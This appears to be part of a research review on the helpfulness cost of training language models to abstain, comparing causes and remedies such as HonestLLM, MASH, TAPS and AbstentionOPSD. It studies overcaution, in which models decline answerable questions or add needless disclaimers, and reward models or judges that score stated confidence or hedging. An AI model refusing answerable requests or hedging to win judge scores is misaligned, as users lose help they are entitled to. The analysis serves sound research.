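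### Which causes fit which tasks

In this table, "measured" means that an experiment varied or counted the cause directly. "Inferred" means that the cause fits the results, or follows from how the task works, but nobody has isolated it.

| Task | Source of the facts | Prompt | Fine-tuning damage | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Measured: a relevant document reduces over-abstention | Measured: an instruction can raise abstention | Measured: training without abstention can also lower accuracy | Inferred: small effect, since answers are checkable |
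| Biographies | Inferred: doubt about memorised facts drives the omissions | Inferred: an instruction would increase refusals | Measured: training on very short answers shortens biographies | Measured: some scores reward refusals |
| Summarising and rewriting | Inferred: the supplied text limits abstention | Inferred: the main test gave no cue to abstain | Inferred: possible, but the main test had no control | Inferred: too few requests to show a modest loss |
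| Creative writing | Measured: refusals occur even when few facts are needed | Inferred: the main test gave no cue to abstain | Inferred: may make stories duller | Inferred: a ceiling in GPT-4's scores may hide a loss |
| Coding | Inferred: the model needs remembered syntax as well as the prompt | Inferred: the main test gave no cue to abstain | Measured: no loss against a control in one study | Measured: two judges disagree about the size of the loss |
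| Mathematics | Inferred: small effect, since the problem supplies the numbers | Inferred: an instruction could increase abstention | Measured: large losses without abstention training, and a strong effect of training order | Inferred: small effect, since answers are checkable |

The evidence is strongest that fine-tuning harms performance in mathematics and that the prompt affects results on short questions. For summarising and rewriting, where studies measured almost no loss of helpfulness, every explanation listed is an inference that hasn't yet been tested.

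### An experiment to separate the causes

The most important addition would be a control model whose training differs only in whether it teaches abstention. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trains a reasoning model on a single word problem about a payphone, leaving out the sentence that gives the initial rate, and trains a control on the same problem with that sentence restored. The control hardly abstained more than the original model, and its accuracy was almost the same (66.1% against 66.9%). The first model's increase in abstention therefore came from the missing information rather than from the extra training.

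Researchers could build several hundred such pairs and train one copy of a model on the incomplete versions and another on the complete ones. They would then give both copies and the original model the same requests in four forms: with or without the necessary facts, and with or without an instruction that the model may admit ignorance. For example, a request for a leaflet about the Sydney Harbour Bridge could come with or without a fact sheet.

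Chen and colleagues' tests would cover factual questions, mathematics, code, chat and instruction-following, but the researchers would have to add summarising, rewriting and creative writing. They should count refusals and missing facts, run the programs, and have the judge rescore each hedged answer with the hedges removed.

Suppose the honesty-trained model scores 0.1 points below the control without the instruction or the fact sheet. If the gap grows to 0.6 with the instruction, the instruction causes most of it. If adding the fact sheet then shrinks the gap back to 0.1, the increase comes from the model's uncertainty about facts. If removing the hedges closes the gap instead, the judge is giving lower scores to answers that express uncertainty.

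The test would need many more requests than earlier ones. Under the earlier assumptions about how scores vary, measuring a gap to within 0.1 points takes about 700 requests for each kind of task. Comparing two such gaps takes about 1,400 in total, nearly twenty times as many as Yang and colleagues had for summarising.

The researchers should also repeat the training several times and test versions of the model saved during each run. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 training steps, but accuracy began to rise only later. Testing an early version would show how much helpfulness the model loses by abstaining, before longer training changes its other skills.

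## What lowers the cost?

Researchers have tried to restore skills that fine-tuning damages, fix rewards that penalise models for expressing doubt, find answers elsewhere when a model abstains, and let developers adjust how cautious a model is.

### Repairing the damage in a second stage

*Know the Unknown* (Li, Tang and Yang, 2024) trains models to answer questions from a supplied passage and to reply "Not Provided" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The test has 3,320 questions paired with a passage that contains the answer and another 3,320 paired with a closely related passage that doesn't. For example, a question about who discovered the photoelectric effect might come with a passage on how Einstein later explained it.

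In the first stage, the model learns only to label each passage "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". In the second, it is trained on 300 answerable questions that carry extra instructions, such as a required tense, length or format. GPT-4 wrote the training answers and revised them until they met every instruction. Li and colleagues reason that a model trained to follow all its instructions will also follow the one about replying "Not Provided", although none of the 300 questions calls for that reply.

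These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

| Training | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then the 300 questions without extra instructions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |
| Second stage only | 84.8% | 59.0% |

Practice without the extra instructions restored most of the lost accuracy but eliminated abstention, so the instructions were needed to preserve it. The fairer baseline for the full method is the second stage alone (last row), which raised accuracy to 84.8%. Adding the first stage lowered that by about five points, a loss that doesn't appear against the other baseline.

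The recovery was less complete in other tests. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model fell from 94.2% to 84.7% on answerable questions and rose from 57.4% to 79.9% on unanswerable ones. On RealtimeQA, a set of 113 questions about current events, Llama 2 got about eleven fewer answerable questions right (88.7% to 71.8%) and about ten more unanswerable ones right (36.7% to 56.0%).

The second stage can also improve a model that learned to abstain by a different method. When Li and colleagues applied it to a model trained with Yang and colleagues' method, its scores rose from 74.7% to 80.4% on answerable questions and from 61.1% to 80.8% on unanswerable ones. All of these tests use factual questions, so they don't show whether a second stage would restore the quality of a model's emails or stories.

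### Admitting a limit and still helping

Another approach is to make the abstention itself more useful. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu et al., 2024) collects 930 requests that should be difficult or impossible for a text-only model without tools. One request asked for the status of flights arriving at Heathrow, and a model invented an answer in which 75% of them were on time. A better reply admits that the model has no live data and suggests the airport's website or a flight tracker.

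Gao and colleagues train models with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in a pair more likely. The first stage uses 1,000 pairs in which one reply is honest and the other isn't, but neither is very good. The second uses 1,000 pairs in which both replies are good and honest, but one scores higher overall.

On 120 test requests, training in separate stages raised the share of honest replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 49% to 92%. The model's combined score for honesty and helpfulness rose from 5.0 to 8.2 out of 10. Separating the stages worked better than training on both sets of pairs at once, which produced 83% honest replies and a combined score of 6.6.

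An LLM judge gives the combined score based on three criteria: how well the reply explains the model's limits, how useful its guidance is, and whether it offers a solution. The first two count for more, so a reply about the Heathrow flights can score well without giving any arrival times, which is reasonable when the model has no way to find them.

The same scoring makes it hard to tell how much honesty reduces helpfulness. The test has few requests that a model could simply fulfil, so a model that added a disclaimer and a list of websites to every answer might score very well. *HonestLLM* uses $e^{10}$ as an example of a calculation where a model should warn about errors and suggest a calculator. The criteria could therefore penalise a model that gives only the correct value, about 22,026, for not explaining its limits or offering guidance.

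The evidence that people agree with the judge is also narrow. As the judge, GPT-4 matched human choices on 91% of 883 pairs, but each pair compared one of GPT-4's original replies with an improved version. A judge that always picked the improved version might also have agreed with people often. Gao and colleagues also used an LLM judge with these criteria to select the training pairs, so the higher scores partly show that the models learned to write replies that the judge scores highly.

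To look for spillover, the researchers tested a fine-tuned model on MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 51.4% to 51.8%, but the MT-Bench score fell about 0.4 points, from 7.7 to 7.3. This is more than six times the largest overall fall in GPT-4's scores for Yang and colleagues' models. But MT-Bench has only 80 two-part questions. The margin of error is about 0.3 points under the milder assumptions used earlier, but if scores vary as much as they probably do for code, it is about 0.55, which is larger than the fall.

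Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to a trade-off between honesty and other abilities. They also suspect that the instructions given to GPT-4 as the judge biased its scores on open-ended tasks such as writing and roleplay. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but rescoring the MT-Bench answers without their disclaimers would show how much of the fall came from GPT-4's judging.

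### Rewarding doubt about poor answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models also favour high numerical confidence. When the researchers added a confidence score to the end of existing answers, the reward models consistently preferred an answer marked 7 to 10 out of 10 to the same answer marked 0 to 3, even when that answer was the worse one in its original pair.

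Leng and colleagues propose two corrections to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common RLHF algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on answers marked with both high and low confidence. The model learns to give the better answer in each pair a higher score when it is marked with high confidence, and the worse answer a higher score when it is marked with low confidence.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. Software removes the confidence statement, has the reward model score the remaining answer, and then adjusts that score:

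$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 0.5:

| Score of the answer alone | Reward at 90% confidence | Reward at 10% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Under PPO-C, expressing more confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. If the reward model gives a correct but plain answer a below-average score, PPO-C will teach the language model to express low confidence in it.

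On the school math problems in GSM8K, PPO-M reduced the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Leng and colleagues report that both methods preserve the models' abilities on the open-ended requests in MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

This is encouraging, but the models might express doubt only when a prompt asks for it. During reinforcement learning, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. If a model learns to give one only on request, it won't express doubt in an ordinary email, so a judge won't penalise it for doing so, but the user won't be warned about a doubtful date. Fein and colleagues' correction deals with phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which are closer to what a user would see in an email.

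### Searching instead of abstaining

A model that can recognise when it doesn't know something could look it up instead of abstaining. In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this with a method called MASH. They later presented the method at ICML 2026 as *MASH: Modeling Abstention via Selective Help-Seeking*.

The model can search Wikipedia up to five times per question. Only correct answers earn a reward, and unnecessary searches reduce it. In the strictest version, attempts that used search earn no reward if any attempt at the same question succeeded without it. The model therefore learns to search mainly when its memory isn't reliable. If a developer then removes the search tool, the software can treat any request to search as an abstention.

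Gul and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples with a random number of searches, so it would try different strategies. Without this step, the strictest version learned never to search on two of the three question sets.

The next table shows results for Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, with the strictest version of MASH. The first and last rows are separate models trained for comparison.

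| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer from memory | 26.0% | 74.0% | 0% |
| MASH without search | 20.9% | 15.5% | 63.6% |
| MASH with search | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0% |
| Trained to search without a penalty | 57.3% | 42.7% | 0% |

With search, MASH got nearly as many questions right as the model trained without a penalty, but used 36% fewer searches. It also got far more right than any model could by abstaining.

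Compared with abstaining, using the search tool added about 35 right answers and 28 wrong ones per 100 questions. Abstaining would be better for users if a wrong answer does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. The reward doesn't penalise wrong answers, so it gives the model no incentive to abstain when a search fails.

Without search, MASH also withholds more known answers than a model trained specifically to abstain. On HotPotQA, where questions often require facts from several pages, MASH declined about 31% of the questions that the original model always got right, compared with about 12% for the other model, which was trained on preference pairs. When search is available, this excess caution delays answers rather than preventing them.

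A better source of help can make it harder to train a model to ask for help selectively. When Gul and colleagues replaced the search tool with one that always returned the right answer, every version of the model learned to ask for help every time. A developer who wants a model to consult an expert only on hard questions would therefore need a training method that keeps it from always asking.

### Passing the question to another model

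Software can also use abstentions to decide when to try another model. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested this on competition mathematics with a chain of four cautious models. Adding a fifth model, trained without a penalty for errors, raised the chain's accuracy from 88.5% to 90.0%, with an average of 1.58 model calls per problem. But the fifth model almost never abstains, so wrong answers must have risen by more than accuracy did, from 6.9% to about 10%.

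Asking the same model again takes less compute, and it can work because random sampling may lead the model to a different line of reasoning. On logic puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model trained with a penalty of 1 from 77.5% to 92.5%. The gains on competition mathematics were smaller.

Repeated attempts work only if the model is usually right when it stops abstaining. Suppose it abstains on 80% of its attempts at a hard question, answers wrongly on 15% and answers correctly on 5%. If the software keeps asking until it gets an answer, that answer will be wrong three times out of four. Limiting the number of attempts would preserve some of the abstentions.

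### Adjusting caution after training

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called TAPS. Like Che and colleagues' method, it leaves the decision to abstain to software, so that developers can adjust it later. The researchers first train the model only to answer correctly. Software then estimates the confidence of each answer and withholds those below an adjustable threshold.

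Semantic entropy estimates a model's confidence by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. Another method uses a probe, a small program trained on graded answers to predict correctness using the model's internal activity. A probe adds little computation to each request, while semantic entropy requires several extra answers.

Zhang and colleagues compared TAPS with three kinds of abstention training on three models and three sets of factual questions. They set TAPS's threshold so that it answered the same share of questions as each trained model. The table shows the average percentage of answers that were wrong. For the two methods with a threshold, it shows the results with a probe. UCPO is a reinforcement learning method that varies the reward for abstaining during training.

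| Method compared | Abstention training | Original model with a threshold | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining, TAPS had an error rate only 1.5 points lower on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where TAPS's error rate was about five points lower. On the other two models, it was slightly higher.

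To find out why TruthRL does better than a threshold on the original model, Zhang and colleagues separate two ways to reduce errors:

$$\text{errors after} = \text{errors before} - \text{net corrections} - \text{wrong answers withheld}$$

For example, suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong. The remaining 70 answers contain 15 errors, or 21%. If training also corrects four more of those 70 answers than it makes wrong, the errors fall to 11, or 16%, even though the method is no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

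This is close to what happened with TruthRL. On average, the original model had got 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined wrong. When a semantic entropy threshold was applied to the original model instead, the figure was 84.6%. Each method therefore withheld a correct answer in about one abstention in six. TruthRL's advantage came from giving better answers, which a developer can also get by training for accuracy.

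By moving the threshold in TAPS, developers can choose what share of questions the model answers. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining gives them much less control, since it moved that share by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. The training for accuracy in TAPS can still cause spillover, and Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on factual questions.

### Caution from a single example

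*AbstentionOPSD* makes a model more cautious with much less training, using only one word problem about a payphone. A frozen copy of the model gets an instruction to answer if the question contains enough information and to abstain otherwise. The copy being trained writes 32 attempts at the problem without that instruction. At each token, training moves the trained copy's probabilities towards those of the instructed copy. After ten updates, the model behaves more as if it had received the instruction.

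The test has 340 questions with an answer and 404 without one, on subjects including mathematics, history and science. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Model | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% |

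Training on one problem produced the most abstention but also the largest loss of correct answers, about 12 out of 340. The model abstained on about 11 answerable questions, which could explain nearly all of this loss.

The instruction alone may be enough if most questions have an answer. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and each lost right answer becomes an abstention, training on the payphone problem is better than the instruction only when more than about 22% of questions lack an answer. An application can also add or remove the instruction for each request, while the training makes the extra caution permanent.

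Developers can make the model less cautious by stopping training earlier. At first, the model still gave an unsupported answer in 43% of cases where it had noted in its reasoning that information was missing. This fell to 15% after two updates, 9% after five and 4.5% after ten. But longer training gradually caused more false abstentions on hard science questions. The method requires a model that already responds to the instruction, and it deals mainly with missing information rather than facts the model never learned.

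### Which remedies work for open-ended requests?

Of these methods, only *HonestLLM* and the two corrections from Leng and colleagues have results on general open-ended requests. Researchers tested the others on short-answer questions that software or a judge could mark right or wrong: factual questions for *Know the Unknown*, MASH and TAPS; puzzles and mathematics for routing; and mathematics, history and science for *AbstentionOPSD*.

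A threshold such as the one in TAPS may be hard to apply to open-ended work. A probe learns from answers marked right or wrong, but a shortened email can leave out one important date and be fine otherwise. Withholding the whole email would be a poor response to doubt about that date. UNIT's appended notes and HALT's partial answers avoid this all-or-nothing choice, though developers have to set HALT's level of caution during training.

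An application could use a confidence threshold for factual questions and turn it off for editing and creative writing, so that it wouldn't withhold a poem. But many requests mix the two kinds of work. For example, a leaflet about the Sydney Harbour Bridge might include both a slogan and the opening date, and the date would still need checking.
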